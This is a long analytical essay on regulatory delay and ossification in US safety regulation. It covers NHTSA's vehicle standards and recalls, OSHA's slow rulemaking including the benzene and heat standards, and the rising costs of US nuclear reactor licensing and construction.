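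Companies could challenge a standard in court before anyone had tried to comply with it. The agency lost six of the ten cases that courts decided between 1968 and 1978, including those over its two most ambitious standards. The first required passive restraints, such as airbags and automatic seat belts, which work without any action by the occupant. Manufacturers were to prove compliance by crashing cars with dummies inside. In *Chrysler* (1972), a federal appeals court ruled that the agency had not specified the dummy precisely enough for the test to be objective. The second standard set stopping distances that heavy trucks could in practice meet only with antilock brakes. In *PACCAR* (1978), another appeals court struck it down because the agency had not shown that the brakes would work reliably on the road.

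An agency that requires new technology can rarely provide evidence of how that technology performs on the road. Manufacturers have no reason to install the equipment before the rule takes effect, and they can challenge the rule in court before then. The agency could easily defend only standards for equipment already in use, which were the least important to the goals of the 1966 Act.

Jordan's finding that agencies usually recover from defeats in court is less reassuring here, because a count of recovered rules would include long-delayed ones as successes. Work on antilock brakes for trucks remained stalled until 1991, thirteen years after *PACCAR*, when Congress ordered the agency to resume it.

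### Why recalls were easier

The courts asked much less of the agency in recall cases. They accepted that a vehicle had a defect if more than a trivial number of safety-related parts had failed. The agency did not have to show why the parts failed or that anyone had been hurt. A failure could count even if owners had overloaded the vehicle, as long as the manufacturer could have foreseen the overloading. The White House's cost-benefit review did not apply to recalls. In 1974 Congress strengthened the recall power by making manufacturers pay for repairs and doubling the fines. Recalls rose from about 15 million vehicles in 1966–70 to over 39 million in 1976–80.

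But a recall can only correct a defect. A 1975 car without airbags that worked as designed had no defect, however badly it protected its driver. In a 2008 study that Mashaw and Harfst cite, investigators attributed only 130 of 5,471 crashes (2.4%) to the condition of the vehicle, and some of those resulted from poor maintenance rather than bad manufacturing. About 95% of the crashes came from driver error or road conditions. A standard, unlike a recall, can make a driver's mistake less likely or easier to survive.

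Recalls also tend to come late. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Defective* points out that people have usually been injured or killed before the manufacturer fixes the fault. McDonald's *Do Auto Recalls Benefit the Public?* (2009) said that nobody, including NHTSA, knew whether the benefits of recalls justified the costs. One econometric study has since estimated that recalling a model reduces its accidents by about 10%. That is surprisingly large given how few crashes begin with a vehicle fault, although recalled models presumably have more faults than most.

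### The airbag rule

The *Chrysler* decision left in force one part of the passive-restraint rule, which let manufacturers fit an ignition interlock instead of airbags. The interlock stopped the car from starting until people had buckled their seat belts. Interlocks appeared in 1974 models, and motorists hated them. Safety advocates estimated that the device might save 10,000 lives a year, but Congress banned it within months, along with any belt warning that buzzed for more than eight seconds. This setback came from public opposition to a device the agency had permitted, and had little to do with procedure.

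The agency later revived the requirement for passive restraints, but the Reagan administration rescinded it in 1981, before it took effect. Officials said they could not tell whether people would use automatic belts. Insurers sued, and in *State Farm* (1983) the Supreme Court unanimously held the rescission arbitrary because the agency had not explained why it did not simply require airbags, even if automatic belts might not work. The agency then reinstated the rule conditionally, still allowing automatic belts instead of airbags. In 1991 Congress ordered it to require airbags in nearly all new cars by the 1997 model year, 25 years after *Chrysler*.

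After *State Farm*, an agency had to justify repealing a rule as carefully as adopting one. The decision gave much less protection to proposed rules. Joan Claybrook, who ran NHTSA under President Carter and had worked on the 1966 Act as a congressional aide, started many rules, but the agency's procedures were so slow that even an administrator who wanted new rules struggled to finish one within a presidential term. Her successors could drop the unfinished ones with little fear that a court would overrule them.

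They could also study proposals indefinitely. An NHTSA engineer told the political scientist Marissa Golden about a proposed rule on child-resistant hooks for rear seats, which were estimated to cost one dollar per car. Raymond Peck, Reagan's first head of the agency, never said he opposed the rule, but he kept sending it back and asking for a hook that cost 97 cents.

### What the missing standards were worth

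The main critic of this account is Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania. In testimony to a Senate subcommittee in 2013, he accepted that NHTSA's output had fallen, from an average of 49 final rule documents a year in 1967–76 to 19 in 1977–86. But he denied that the agency had retreated from rulemaking, noting that it still issued a substantial number of rules and did not lose unusually often in court overall. He also found that recalls did not increase after the court decisions that supposedly caused the shift.

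Mashaw and Harfst reply that most of the later rules hardly mattered. They cite a 2004 NHTSA study in which 50 of 59 standards had no demonstrated effect, or only a negligible one, on the cost and weight of cars. The agency lacked data on many of the 50, so some may have had larger effects. A companion study estimated that equipment covered by the standards saved about 23,000 lives in 2002. Seven standards, including the one on seat belts and airbags, accounted for 97.5% of those lives, all dating from the early 1970s or before.

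These figures are a good response to an argument based on counting documents, because a count gives a trivial amendment the same weight as the airbag rule. They do not support the claim that court defeats caused the growth in recalls. They also raise a problem for Mashaw and Harfst, who point out that manufacturers had introduced all 18 life-saving car technologies in the study before a standard required them. Fourteen were already in at least half of new cars when the standard took effect. So even in its most productive period, the agency mostly spread existing equipment, and it is hard to say how many lives the missing standards would have saved.

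### Rules that follow the industry

Between 1991 and 2012 Congress passed eight statutes ordering NHTSA to write particular standards, and the agency began to issue more rules. Most of these rules required equipment that manufacturers were already installing or planned to install, such as electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid. Manufacturers therefore had little reason to sue. In the three decades to 2015, NHTSA lost only one challenge to its rules, in a case brought on behalf of the people the rule was supposed to protect, who argued that it was too weak.

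By 2017, according to Mashaw and Harfst, the agency mainly published star ratings from crash tests, arranged voluntary agreements with manufacturers, issued guidance and ordered recalls. In some recent years it had recalled more vehicles than the industry sold. For self-driving cars it preferred policy statements, which it called non-binding but suggested it might enforce through recalls. This is the non-rule rulemaking that McGarity described. Mashaw and Harfst see it as a resourceful adaptation by officials who wanted their agency to survive, but doubt it can fully replace mandatory standards.

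### The benzene decision

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 gave OSHA two years to adopt existing industry standards without public comment, and it adopted many. Most of them have never changed. To replace one, OSHA has to go through the full rulemaking procedure, which became much more demanding in 1980.

In 1980 a divided Supreme Court struck down OSHA's new limit for benzene, a solvent that causes leukaemia. OSHA had cut the permitted level in workplace air from ten parts per million to one. Its policy was to assume that no level of a carcinogen was safe and to require the lowest feasible level. The Court ruled that OSHA first had to show that workers faced a "significant risk" under the existing limit. OSHA took seven years to issue a replacement, which again set the limit at one part per million.

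The decision has a reasonable basis, because an agency that can regulate any trace of a carcinogen without estimating the risk may impose enormous costs to prevent almost no deaths. But OSHA now conducts a quantitative risk assessment for each health standard and must also show that meeting the new limit is technically possible and affordable for every affected industry. Its staff visit workplaces to gather the data, usually only with the employer's consent.

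### Ninety-three months

In *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the 58 significant standards that OSHA completed between 1981 and 2010. OSHA took an average of seven years and nine months to complete each of these standards after first announcing publicly that it was working on it. The times ranged from 15 months to 19 years.

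| Standards completed in | Number | Average months, start to finish | Average months after proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980s | 24 | 70 | 30 |
| 1990s | 23 | 118 | 50 |
| 2000s | 10 | 91 | 36 |
| 2010 | 1 | – | – |
| All | 58 | 93 | 39 |

On average, OSHA took 54 of the 93 months to propose a standard. This supports Pierce's complaint about studies that measure delay from the proposal, since at OSHA they would miss more than half of it. The averages also leave out unfinished standards, such as the silica standard OSHA had been working on since 1997.

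The experts and officials GAO interviewed mainly blamed the procedural requirements added since 1980, changing priorities, and the courts. Under the 1970 Act, judges may uphold an OSHA standard only if "substantial evidence" supports it, which is generally a stricter test than most agencies face. Some experts thought that past defeats had led OSHA to try to write standards that could survive any lawsuit. OSHA officials denied this and said the agency expected to be sued whatever it did.

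Insurance Journal's *OSHA Hit for Taking Too Long to Adopt Workplace Safety Rules* (2012) reports that, according to the auditors, OSHA took about 50 percent longer to adopt rules than the Environmental Protection Agency and at least twice as long as the Transportation Department, to which NHTSA belongs. If that is right, OSHA is an extreme case, and its timetable should not be taken as typical of federal rulemaking.

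### The heat standard

Campaigners petitioned OSHA in 2011 for an emergency standard to protect workers from heat. The agency can issue such a standard at once if workers face "grave danger", but must replace it with a permanent one within six months. It had issued nine since 1971, and courts had fully or partly blocked five. In the last case, in 1983, OSHA estimated that six months of a lower asbestos limit would prevent at least 80 eventual deaths, but the court found the estimate too uncertain. OSHA did not issue an emergency standard for heat.

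OSHA began work on an ordinary heat standard in 2021 and in 2024 proposed one that would require employers to assess and control heat hazards. Inside Climate News' *OSHA proposed heat protections for workers* (2026) reports that the agency now plans a revised proposal by the end of 2026 and a final rule by October 2027, though neither date is binding. On that schedule the standard would take about six years, less than the average in GAO's sample.

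OSHA's heat standard may never be finished. In July 2026 a House committee passed a bill that would bar the agency from completing it or issuing any similar standard, according to BlueGreen Alliance's *As Congress Moves to Hamper Worker Heat Protections* (2026). The alliance campaigns for the standard and cites research suggesting that it could prevent up to 1,500 deaths a year. Official statistics show an average of only 34 heat deaths a year between 1992 and 2022, but they probably miss many deaths in which heat contributed to something like a heart attack. Nobody can say with much confidence how many deaths the delay causes, because the two figures differ by a factor of more than forty.

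In the meantime OSHA relies on enforcing the general duty clause of the 1970 Act, which requires employers to protect workers from recognised hazards even where no specific standard exists. The agency has extended its programme of heat inspections through 2031 (Occupational Health & Safety, *Federal Heat Safety Enforcement Program Extended Through 2031*, 2026). *The Heat Stress Standard and the Employer's Decision Dilemma* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2026) reports that enforcement is expanding while the rule is unfinished, and that employers have to choose for themselves which measure of heat should trigger protection. Inspections under the clause also take a lot of staff time, because OSHA must prove in each case that the industry recognised the hazard and that the employer failed to take reasonable precautions.

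### Strict standards and few standards

In *The Dilemma of Toxic Substance Regulation* (1988), the policy scholar John Mendeloff argued instead that OSHA wrote few standards partly because it made each one so strict. Very strict limits are expensive to meet, so companies contest the science, the cost estimates and finally the rule itself in court. On his argument, over-caution about one chemical causes ossification, because OSHA spends years on it while workers exposed to hundreds of others get no protection. He thought the agency should write more standards and make each one milder.

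These numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose 50 chemicals each kill 100 workers a decade, and OSHA has 100 staff-years to spend on standards in that time. A strict standard for one chemical prevents 90 deaths but takes 20 staff-years, because companies fight it at every stage. A milder standard prevents 60 deaths and takes 4 staff-years. OSHA can write 5 strict standards and prevent 450 deaths, or 25 milder ones and prevent 1,500.

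Milder standards lose this advantage if companies fight them almost as hard as strict ones. If each milder standard takes 15 staff-years, OSHA can finish only six and prevent 360 deaths, fewer than with the strict standards. A milder standard in this example saves two-thirds as many lives as a strict one, so it is the better choice only if it takes less than two-thirds of the effort. Mendeloff's argument therefore depends on how much less companies resist milder rules.

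The evidence is mixed on whether milder rules meet less opposition. A car industry executive, asked why manufacturers opposed even minor NHTSA proposals, reportedly explained that tying the agency up in little things kept it from getting to the big ones. An industry that reasons this way won't drop its opposition because a rule is mild. On the other hand, manufacturers did stop suing NHTSA when its rules required little more than they were already doing. Those rules avoided lawsuits but lost most of their effect, whereas Mendeloff's argument depends on standards that are mild enough to avoid a long fight but still save many lives.

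In January 1989 OSHA set or updated exposure limits for more than 400 substances in a single rule. The rule took just under 15 months, the shortest of the 58 standards in GAO's sample. Companies challenged it, and so did the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, which considered some limits too weak. In 1992 a federal appeals court struck down the whole rule because OSHA had not shown, for each substance, that existing exposure posed a significant risk and that the new limit reduced that risk as far as feasible.

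OSHA could write many moderate limits quickly, as Mendeloff hoped, but it could not defend them in court. The court required separate proof for each substance, so combining the limits avoided little of the work, and the feasibility test made deliberately mild limits legally vulnerable. Labor Department officials told GAO that the decision discouraged them from combining standards again. Mendeloff may well have been right about the trade-off, but Congress would probably have to change the law before OSHA could act on it.

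### Politics, money or the courts

Hostile administrations explain only part of the decline in rulemaking at NHTSA. The agency reported that no major new standard took effect between 1974 and 1986, so the decline began well before 1981, when Reagan took office and John Dingell, a Michigan congressman, became chair of the relevant House committee. Reagan's appointees prolonged the decline by stopping rules, and Dingell, who chaired the committee until 1995, blocked attempts to revive them.

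The pattern at OSHA is less clear. It completed 24 significant standards in the 1980s, mostly under Reagan, and took less time over them than over those it completed in the 1990s, but the comparison is unfair to the 1990s because OSHA only opened in 1971. Few standards completed in the early 1980s could have taken more than ten years, while several begun in 1977 were not finished until the 1990s and raised that decade's average.

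An administration that wants to loosen protections has to follow the same procedure. In July 2025 OSHA proposed to relax its respirator rules for asbestos, lead and other substances. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Seeks to Weaken Respirator Protections for Workers* describes extended comment periods, hearings, and an advisory committee's 5–4 vote against dropping medical checks. By late October 2026, nearly sixteen months after the proposals, the changes were still not final. That is well short of OSHA's 39-month average, so it is too early to call them ossified.

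Money affects how quickly agencies write rules. NHTSA lost nearly a third of its professional staff during the Reagan years, while the White House was asking for more analysis. OSHA normally assigns about five people to a standard. In the late 1990s it put nearly 50 full-time staff on an ergonomics standard, which covered injuries from lifting and repetitive work, and finished it a year after proposing it. Several other standards stalled because their staff had moved to ergonomics. Congress then annulled the ergonomics standard, so even an agency with enough staff to write a rule quickly needs political support to keep it.

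The best evidence that the law matters comes from comparing OSHA with the Mine Safety and Health Administration. Both belong to the Labor Department and have served under the same presidents, but courts apply a more lenient test to the mine agency's rules. According to GAO, the mine agency issued five emergency standards between 1987 and 2012, none of which was challenged in court, while OSHA issued none. The comparison is imperfect because the mine agency deals with one industry and inspects every mine at least twice a year, so it knows much more about the hazards before it starts writing a rule.

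OSHA's speed varied a great deal even under the same law. Congress or a court had set a timetable for nine of the 58 standards, and these took an average of 55 months. Based on the overall average, the other 49 took about 100 months on average. Congress exempted at least three of the nine from some procedural steps, and it may have chosen hazards that were easier to regulate. Still, the size of the gap suggests that much of the delay comes from officials setting work aside, and that a deadline makes them resume it.

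The reasons for some of the delays are probably lost. According to Safety+Health's *A delayed process*, Revae Moran, who directed GAO's study, said that nobody had documented why the scaffold standard took 19 years. EHS Today's *GAO Chief* also quotes her as saying that in some cases the auditors could not tell why OSHA took so long.

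## US reactor licensing: accumulating requirements and rising costs

While OSHA and NHTSA struggled to write new standards, leaving people without protection they might have had, American reactor regulators wrote many requirements. In 1973 alone they published 36 new guides to the design and construction of nuclear plants (Benson 2022, *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*), and builders often had to alter plants that were already half finished. Reactor licensing is also a form of approval regulation, because a utility needed a construction permit to build a reactor and an operating licence to run it.

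From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted civilian nuclear power and regulated its safety. A utility applied for a construction permit with a preliminary safety analysis before it had finished the design, then applied for an operating licence with a final analysis during construction. This let utilities start building early, but they might spend hundreds of millions of dollars before they knew whether the regulator would license the plant. A backfit is a new requirement for a plant that is already licensed or under construction.

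### More and larger reactors

Manufacturers sold four reactors to American utilities in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967, according to an official history from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over the regulatory work of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). Many of these reactors were designed to produce 800 to 1,100 megawatts, but operators had experience only with units of about 200 megawatts or less. Between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's caseload grew by about 600 percent and its regulatory staff by about 50 percent, so the caseload per employee at least quadrupled.

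*Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average time to obtain a construction permit rose from 13 months in 1966 to 37 months in 1970. The official history gives a much smaller rise, from about a year in 1965 to over 18 months by 1970. The figures may differ because one set dates each case by its application and the other by its permit. Many applications from 1970 were still waiting in July 1971, when a court decision halted licensing. Benson's averages fit this explanation. Permits that the AEC issued before the decision had taken 14 months, while applications under review at the time of the decision took 40.

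The shortage of reviewers accounts for some of the early delay, but the cases had also become harder. At a small reactor, engineers trusted the containment building to hold the radioactive material even if the core melted. In 1967 an AEC task force concluded that the building might fail at a large reactor if the emergency cooling did not work. Researchers in Idaho then tested emergency cooling on a model core nine inches long, and about 90 percent of the water flowed out through the broken pipe without reaching the core. A real reactor's core was 12 feet long, and the model was too different to show whether emergency cooling would work in one, but nobody had expected the result.

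The AEC tried to keep the tests from the public and even from its overseers in Congress. After the news came out, it held 18 months of hearings on emergency cooling. It then applied its new criteria to reactors it had already licensed, which it rarely did with major requirements.

### Calvert Cliffs and a new commission

The National Environmental Policy Act, in force from January 1970, required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their decisions. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was short of staff and feared further delay, so it planned to rely on other agencies' assessments and to discuss environmental issues at a licensing hearing only if someone raised them. Opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland sued. In July 1971 the D.C. Circuit ruled that the AEC's interpretation "makes a mockery of the Act" and that the agency had to prepare its own environmental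 impact statements. The AEC did not appeal, and licensing stopped for 18 months while it changed its procedures.

In this case a court clearly slowed an agency down by adding a procedural step, an effect that was hard to establish from the Interior Department's figures. But the decision explains only part of the trend. Benson notes that reviews were already getting longer in the late 1960s. Operating licence reviews took an average of 21 months before the decision and 82 months for applications filed after it. They kept getting longer through the 1970s, long after the staff had learned to write impact statements. However, these reviews ran alongside construction, so slow construction also lengthened them.

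Congress abolished the AEC in 1974 for being too close to the industry. The AEC's critics had complained that an agency promoting reactors could not regulate them properly. Congress gave its regulatory work to the NRC, which opened in 1975.

In March 1979 one of the reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Most investigators blamed a combination of equipment failure, poor design, weak operator training and inadequate procedures, according to GAO's *Three Mile Island* (1980). The NRC issued no operating licences until February 1980 while its staff dealt with the accident. It then tightened requirements for operator training and emergency planning.

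### Two reactors at Beaver Valley

Longstreth and colleagues illustrate the change with two reactors at the same site in Pennsylvania.

| Beaver Valley | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Construction permit | June 1970 | May 1974 |
| Operating licence | July 1976 | August 1987 |
| Time between them | 6 years 1 month | 13 years 3 months |

Delay on this scale is expensive even if it adds no construction work. At 10 percent interest, a dollar borrowed on the day of the construction permit would have grown to a debt of about $1.80 by the time unit 1 had its operating licence, and about $3.50 by the time unit 2 did.

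Because the two units share a site, differences in geology or local geography cannot explain the gap. But regulation was not the only thing that changed between 1970 and 1987. Interest rates rose, electricity demand grew more slowly than utilities had forecast, and companies short of cash had reason to slow down. The NRC's pause after Three Mile Island lasted under a year, so it explains little of the extra seven years. Engineers estimated in 1980 that a typical plant would need 70 months from breaking ground to operational testing. Unit 2 took 159 months between its two licences, which suggests that something besides the ordinary requirements of the period delayed it.

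### The ratchet

The classic argument that regulators priced nuclear power out of the market comes from Bernard Cohen's *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990). Cohen, a physicist who strongly supported nuclear power, reported that large plants completed in the early 1970s typically cost $170 million, while plants of the same size completed in 1983 averaged $1.7 billion. Consumer prices had only slightly more than doubled in that time. He questioned the claim by opponents of nuclear power that incompetent builders were to blame, since the same builders had managed so well ten years earlier. Even Duke Power, reputedly one of the most efficient utilities, paid $181 per kilowatt for its Oconee plants in 1973–74 and $1,703 for its Catawba plants in 1985–87.

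On Cohen's account, the public became worried about reactors in the early 1970s, and regulators responded in the only way they could, by demanding more safety equipment. Between the early and late 1970s, by one estimate he cites, regulation increased the steel in a plant of a given output by 41 percent, the concrete by 27 percent, the piping by 50 percent and the electrical cable by 36 percent. He compared the process to a ratchet wrench, because the NRC kept early requirements even after experience had shown them to be needlessly strict.

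Changes during construction raised costs the most. Builders had to fit new equipment into rooms whose walls were already standing, and sometimes had to chip out finished concrete. A supervisor who found a pipe in the way of a valve could no longer just move the pipe a few inches. He had to send the change to head office for a new earthquake analysis while the pipefitters waited. Some builders added features that no rule required, in case they soon became mandatory. Each day of delay in finishing a plant typically cost more than a million dollars.

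Cohen concluded that regulation had quadrupled the cost of a plant, half through longer construction and half through extra labour and materials. Engineers told him privately that the extra spending had not made plants any safer, because a plant with more pipes has more places where a pipe can break. He thought the regulators of 1967–73 had been right to consider their plants safe enough. He saw no technical discovery that justified spending more, apart from the lessons of Three Mile Island, which added only a few percent to costs.

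That last claim is hard to accept, because the AEC had learned that containment might fail at a large reactor, and its first tests of emergency cooling had gone badly. Rothwell (1992), in *Can Nuclear Power Compete*, also points to the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, which slowed licensing before Three Mile Island did. Cohen is more convincing when he says that later research was reassuring about emergency cooling and that regulators should have relaxed their rules. They relaxed some in the 1980s, too late to help plants that builders had already altered or abandoned. In 1988 the NRC allowed utilities to replace the deliberately pessimistic cooling calculations of the 1970s with realistic ones. It also restricted backfits that decade, normally requiring its staff to show a substantial safety gain that justifies the cost.

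Inflation also accounted for more of the quadrupling than Cohen allowed. He relied on estimates by United Engineers, a construction firm, that multiplied the basic cost of a plant by a factor for rising prices and interest. The factor was 1.45 for an eight-year project started in 1973, with inflation at 4 percent, and 3.2 for a twelve-year project started in 1980, with inflation at 12 percent. If the factor grows at a steady rate over the life of a project, stretching construction from seven years to twelve adds about 26 percent to the cost at the lower inflation rate and about 62 percent at the higher one, less than a doubling in both cases.

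### Radiation doses and the meaning of "reasonably"

A more radical version of the critique concerns the linear no-threshold model (LNT), which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to radiation dose, with no safe dose. Under this model, the predicted number of cancers is the number of people multiplied by the average dose and the risk per unit of dose.

In 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, two scientists at an AEC-funded laboratory, used this kind of reasoning to attack the agency's limits. They calculated that if everyone in the United States received the permitted population dose of 0.17 rem a year, it would cause 17,000 extra cancers annually. For about 200 million people, the total dose would be 34 million person-rem, so their figure implies one cancer for every 2,000 person-rem. The model would still predict 170 cancers at a hundredth of that dose, so by this reasoning any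 further reduction would have some benefit.

The AEC replied that Gofman and Tamplin had extrapolated from much higher doses, and that the whole country could not receive a dose that the rules allowed only at a plant's boundary. Both points were sound. The second concerns the size of the dose and does not count against the linear no-threshold (LNT) model. Whether risks at high doses can be extrapolated to very small ones remains unresolved, because any extra cancers from very small doses are too few to detect among those that would occur anyway. Regulators use LNT as a cautious assumption, and it may overstate or understate the risk.

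If no dose is safe, a regulator needs some rule for when to stop reducing doses. In 1971 the AEC proposed that plants keep their releases "as low as practicable", and in 1975 the NRC adopted the principle as ALARA, "as low as reasonably achievable". Devanney argues in *ALARA* that this amounts to no limit. In his view, regulators treat any requirement as reasonable if nuclear power can still compete after meeting it, so they add requirements until nuclear electricity costs as much as coal power. A company that invented a cheaper reactor would gain nothing, because new requirements would use up the savings.

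The text of the rule does not support him. The NRC's definition requires every reasonable effort to keep doses as far below the limits as is practical, but it weighs the cost of improvements against their benefits to public health, not against the price of coal. For releases from power plants, the 1975 rule also set a provisional value of $1,000 per person-rem avoided. A plant must install a filter that costs $300,000 a year if it spares the people living within 50 miles a total of 500 person-rem, at $600 each, but not if it spares them only 100, at $3,000 each. If 2,000 person-rem causes one cancer, the rule would have a utility spend up to $2 million to prevent one. Breyer found that agencies lacked this kind of stopping point when they tried to eliminate the last 10 percent of a risk.

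Devanney's claim is mainly about regulatory practice, and officials do have discretion over words such as "reasonable" and "practical". But his main example of excess, though a good illustration of disproportionate fear, comes from a government laboratory in Idaho rather than a commercial power plant. Staff there dug up half a mile of road after a cask dripped slightly radioactive water, and the paving company resurfaced it with material that was naturally more radioactive than what the staff had removed. His theory also predicts that regulators would have stopped adding requirements once nuclear power cost as much as coal, but by his own account they did not.

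ALARA could not have caused most of the rise in construction costs, because it governs radiation doses from normal work, and much of the added equipment was there to prevent or contain accidents. In 1968 most plants released less than 3 percent of the permitted radioactivity in liquids and less than 1 percent in gases. When the AEC proposed in 1971 to cut permitted releases by a factor of about 100, many plants were already releasing roughly that little.

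### The best plants and the median plants

United Engineers also estimated what a plant would cost if a company could build it almost overnight, with no interest or price rises during construction. It based one estimate on the median experience of builders and another on that of a small group with the lowest costs.

| Estimated building cost, 1976–88 | Rise per year | Total rise after general inflation |
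|---|---|---|
| Median nuclear plant | 13.6% | 2.4-fold |
| Best nuclear plants | 8.4% | 1.35-fold |
| Coal plants | 7.7% | 1.25-fold |

All the nuclear builders answered to the same regulator, yet the cost of the best plants rose only a little faster than that of coal plants. Materials cost about the same at the median nuclear plant as at the best ones, so the gap between them was almost entirely in labour. In 1987 labour cost $1,520 per kilowatt at the median plant and $660 at the best ones. On-site supervision alone cost five times as much at the median plant.

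Cohen attributed the gap in costs between reactors to what he called "regulatory turbulence". Some reactors had small containment buildings with no room for new equipment. Some managers stayed in close contact with the NRC and anticipated its changes, while others waited for the public announcement. If he is right, changing requirements were very expensive for builders who were unlucky or badly prepared, and fairly cheap for the rest.

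The comparison probably makes the best group look better than it was, because United Engineers picked that group for its low costs and it must include some lucky projects. The figures also begin in 1976, after the rules had tightened rapidly for several years. Still, they make it difficult to attribute the whole cost increase at the median plant to the content of the rules.

### Regulation or low productivity

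Critics of nuclear power have also blamed regulation for much of the expense. In *Dismal Science Meets Nuclear Power*, the energy economist Charles Komanoff, one of the industry's sharpest opponents, attributes a sixfold rise in real costs over fifteen years to the greater complexity and scope of new reactors and to closer regulatory surveillance. In a 1981 book, he had compared plants completed in the 1970s and found that real costs more than doubled between 1971 and 1978, before the accident at Three Mile Island could have affected them.

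Komanoff also offered a reason for the tightening. If the number of reactors doubles, an accident somewhere in the country becomes twice as likely unless each reactor becomes twice as safe. A regulator who wants to keep the national risk constant must therefore demand more of each new plant as the industry grows. He and Cohen largely agree that regulation raised costs, but they disagree about whether regulators had a good reason.

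In a 2007 paper, Jonathan Koomey and Nathan Hultman reconstructed the cost of electricity from 99 American reactors. Costs varied widely, and a minority of plants were extremely expensive. Those few plants raise the average a great deal, so it can be misleading.

In a 2020 paper in the journal *Joule*, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues studied why reactor costs rose. According to the Institute for Progress, a think tank, they attributed 72 percent of the increase over roughly the same years as the United Engineers table to indirect costs, such as paying engineers and managers. In a separate model of the containment building, they found that its cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and they traced only part of the increase to safety rules. At recent plants, workers installed materials up to 13 times more slowly than industry estimates assumed.

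The share of the cost increase attributed to safety rules and the share attributed to low productivity overlap, so they don't separate the effect of regulation from the effect of bad management. When pipefitters stand idle because an inspector is late or head office has to approve a change, their wages appear in the accounts as low productivity. Companies may also have hired many of the extra engineers because of regulation. But workers also stand idle when drawings are unfinished or parts arrive late. Separating these causes would require records of why each crew was waiting, which a breakdown of costs by building or type of labour does not contain.

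### Interest, demand and management

Some of the early plants were cheap because their manufacturers sold them at a loss. In 1963 General Electric agreed to build the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for a fixed $66 million, expecting to lose money but win later orders. Westinghouse followed, and the two companies lost hundreds of millions of dollars on such contracts. Several of Cohen's cheapest examples, including the Dresden and Quad Cities plants near Chicago, were sold this way, so his comparison starts from an artificially low price. Duke Power's costs are the better test because the company built its own plants, and they rose nearly fourfold after adjusting for general inflation.

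High interest rates hurt nuclear power more than coal because most of the cost of nuclear electricity comes from building the plant. Slower growth in demand left utilities with half-built reactors that they no longer needed so soon. *Nuclear regulation*, a historical survey from the California Institute of Technology, attributes the delays since 1974 to the utilities and says that before 1972, shortages among suppliers were as serious as licensing bottlenecks. Utilities ordered no reactors after 1978 and completed none of those they ordered after 1974, so the rules that followed the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island could not have caused the collapse in orders, though they made it harder to recover from.

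The most common complaint about the industry was bad management. *Nuclear Follies* (Cook, 1985), a Forbes cover story, blamed the failure of nuclear power on the companies themselves. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Cheap dreams, expensive realities* still quotes the magazine's description of the industry as "the largest managerial disaster in business history". Congress's Office of Technology Assessment described a plant in Washington State that its owners halted at 60 percent complete, after spending $2.1 billion. The office also noted that other nuclear plants were producing reliable electricity at low cost.

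Costs rose at almost every utility, including well-managed ones, so bad management cannot easily explain the overall increase. It does help explain why some utilities paid much more than others. Most plants were custom designs, and many companies began building before they had finished the drawings. Four identical reactors at Byron and Braidwood in Illinois cost $1,880 per kilowatt in 1985–87, little more than half the $3,326 for the single Millstone 3 reactor in Connecticut. Benson found that applicants with standard designs also had to amend their safety reports less often, though he had too few cases to be confident.

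### France, South Korea and Georgia

In a 2016 study of 349 reactors in seven countries, Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus found that costs rose much less in most countries than in the United States. In South Korea, the cost per kilowatt fell by about half over nearly four decades, which suggests that the technology was not bound to become more expensive. Reason's *The New Nuclear Energy Revolution* presented the study as evidence that regulation after Three Mile Island was largely to blame for American costs. That claim is too strong, since American costs were already rising quickly before the accident and the United States and South Korea differed in much besides regulation.

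Koomey, Hultman and others objected in published replies that the study used overnight costs, which exclude interest and so leave out much of the cost of delay. They also doubted the South Korean figures, which came from the country's own industry and had no independent audit. Lovering and her colleagues defended overnight costs as the fairest way to compare plants built at very different interest rates. Overnight costs are reasonable for studying what builders spend on construction itself, but they are a poor measure of the harm from a slow regulator.

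France and South Korea each relied mainly on one state-owned utility, which ordered reactors in series and kept experienced crews at work. Neither gave opponents as many opportunities for hearings and lawsuits as American law did. Because both countries had all these advantages, comparing them with the United States does not show which mattered most. French costs still roughly doubled between the first and last plants of the national programme, according to the state auditors. In South Korea, investigators discovered in 2012 and 2013 that suppliers had forged safety certificates for thousands of reactor parts, so some of the apparent efficiency may have been due to weak checking.

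The Vogtle plant in Georgia was a test of a new American system, in which the NRC granted permission to build and operate in a single licence so that a utility would know the requirements before it started. The owners applied in 2008 and received the licence for two reactors in 2012. They expected to spend about $14 billion and finish by 2017. The second reactor entered service in 2024, and the total cost exceeded $35 billion.

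Most of the overrun came after the NRC had approved the project. Designers had not completed the detailed drawings, factories delivered faulty modules, and Westinghouse, the reactor's designer, went bankrupt in 2017. The NRC was partly responsible, because its rule on aircraft impacts forced design changes before construction and builders needed its approval when they departed from the licensed plans. Fixing the requirements in advance did not keep costs under control. France had a similar experience at Flamanville, where a reactor begun in 2007 took 17 years to connect to the grid and cost about four times its original budget. Both countries had gone many years without starting a reactor, and the loss of practice probably contributed a great deal to the overruns.

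### Whether the scrutiny improved safety

Because an expensive requirement can still be worth having, Benson asked whether reactors that spent longer under review later ran more safely. He counted mandatory reports of low-level safety incidents, such as unplanned shutdowns or safety system failures, at 115 reactors between 1984 and 2020. He compared reactors at the same point in history and adjusted for their size, age, ownership and builders' experience.

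A reactor whose operating licence took 1 percent longer had about 0.4 percent fewer incident reports. The average review had grown almost fourfold, from 21 to 82 months. By this estimate, an increase of that size is associated with 42 percent fewer reports. Benson does not claim that longer reviews caused the decrease. A utility that built slowly may have had more time to find its own mistakes, and its review would also have lasted longer. The incidents he counted were minor, and no study of this size could measure the risk of a meltdown directly.

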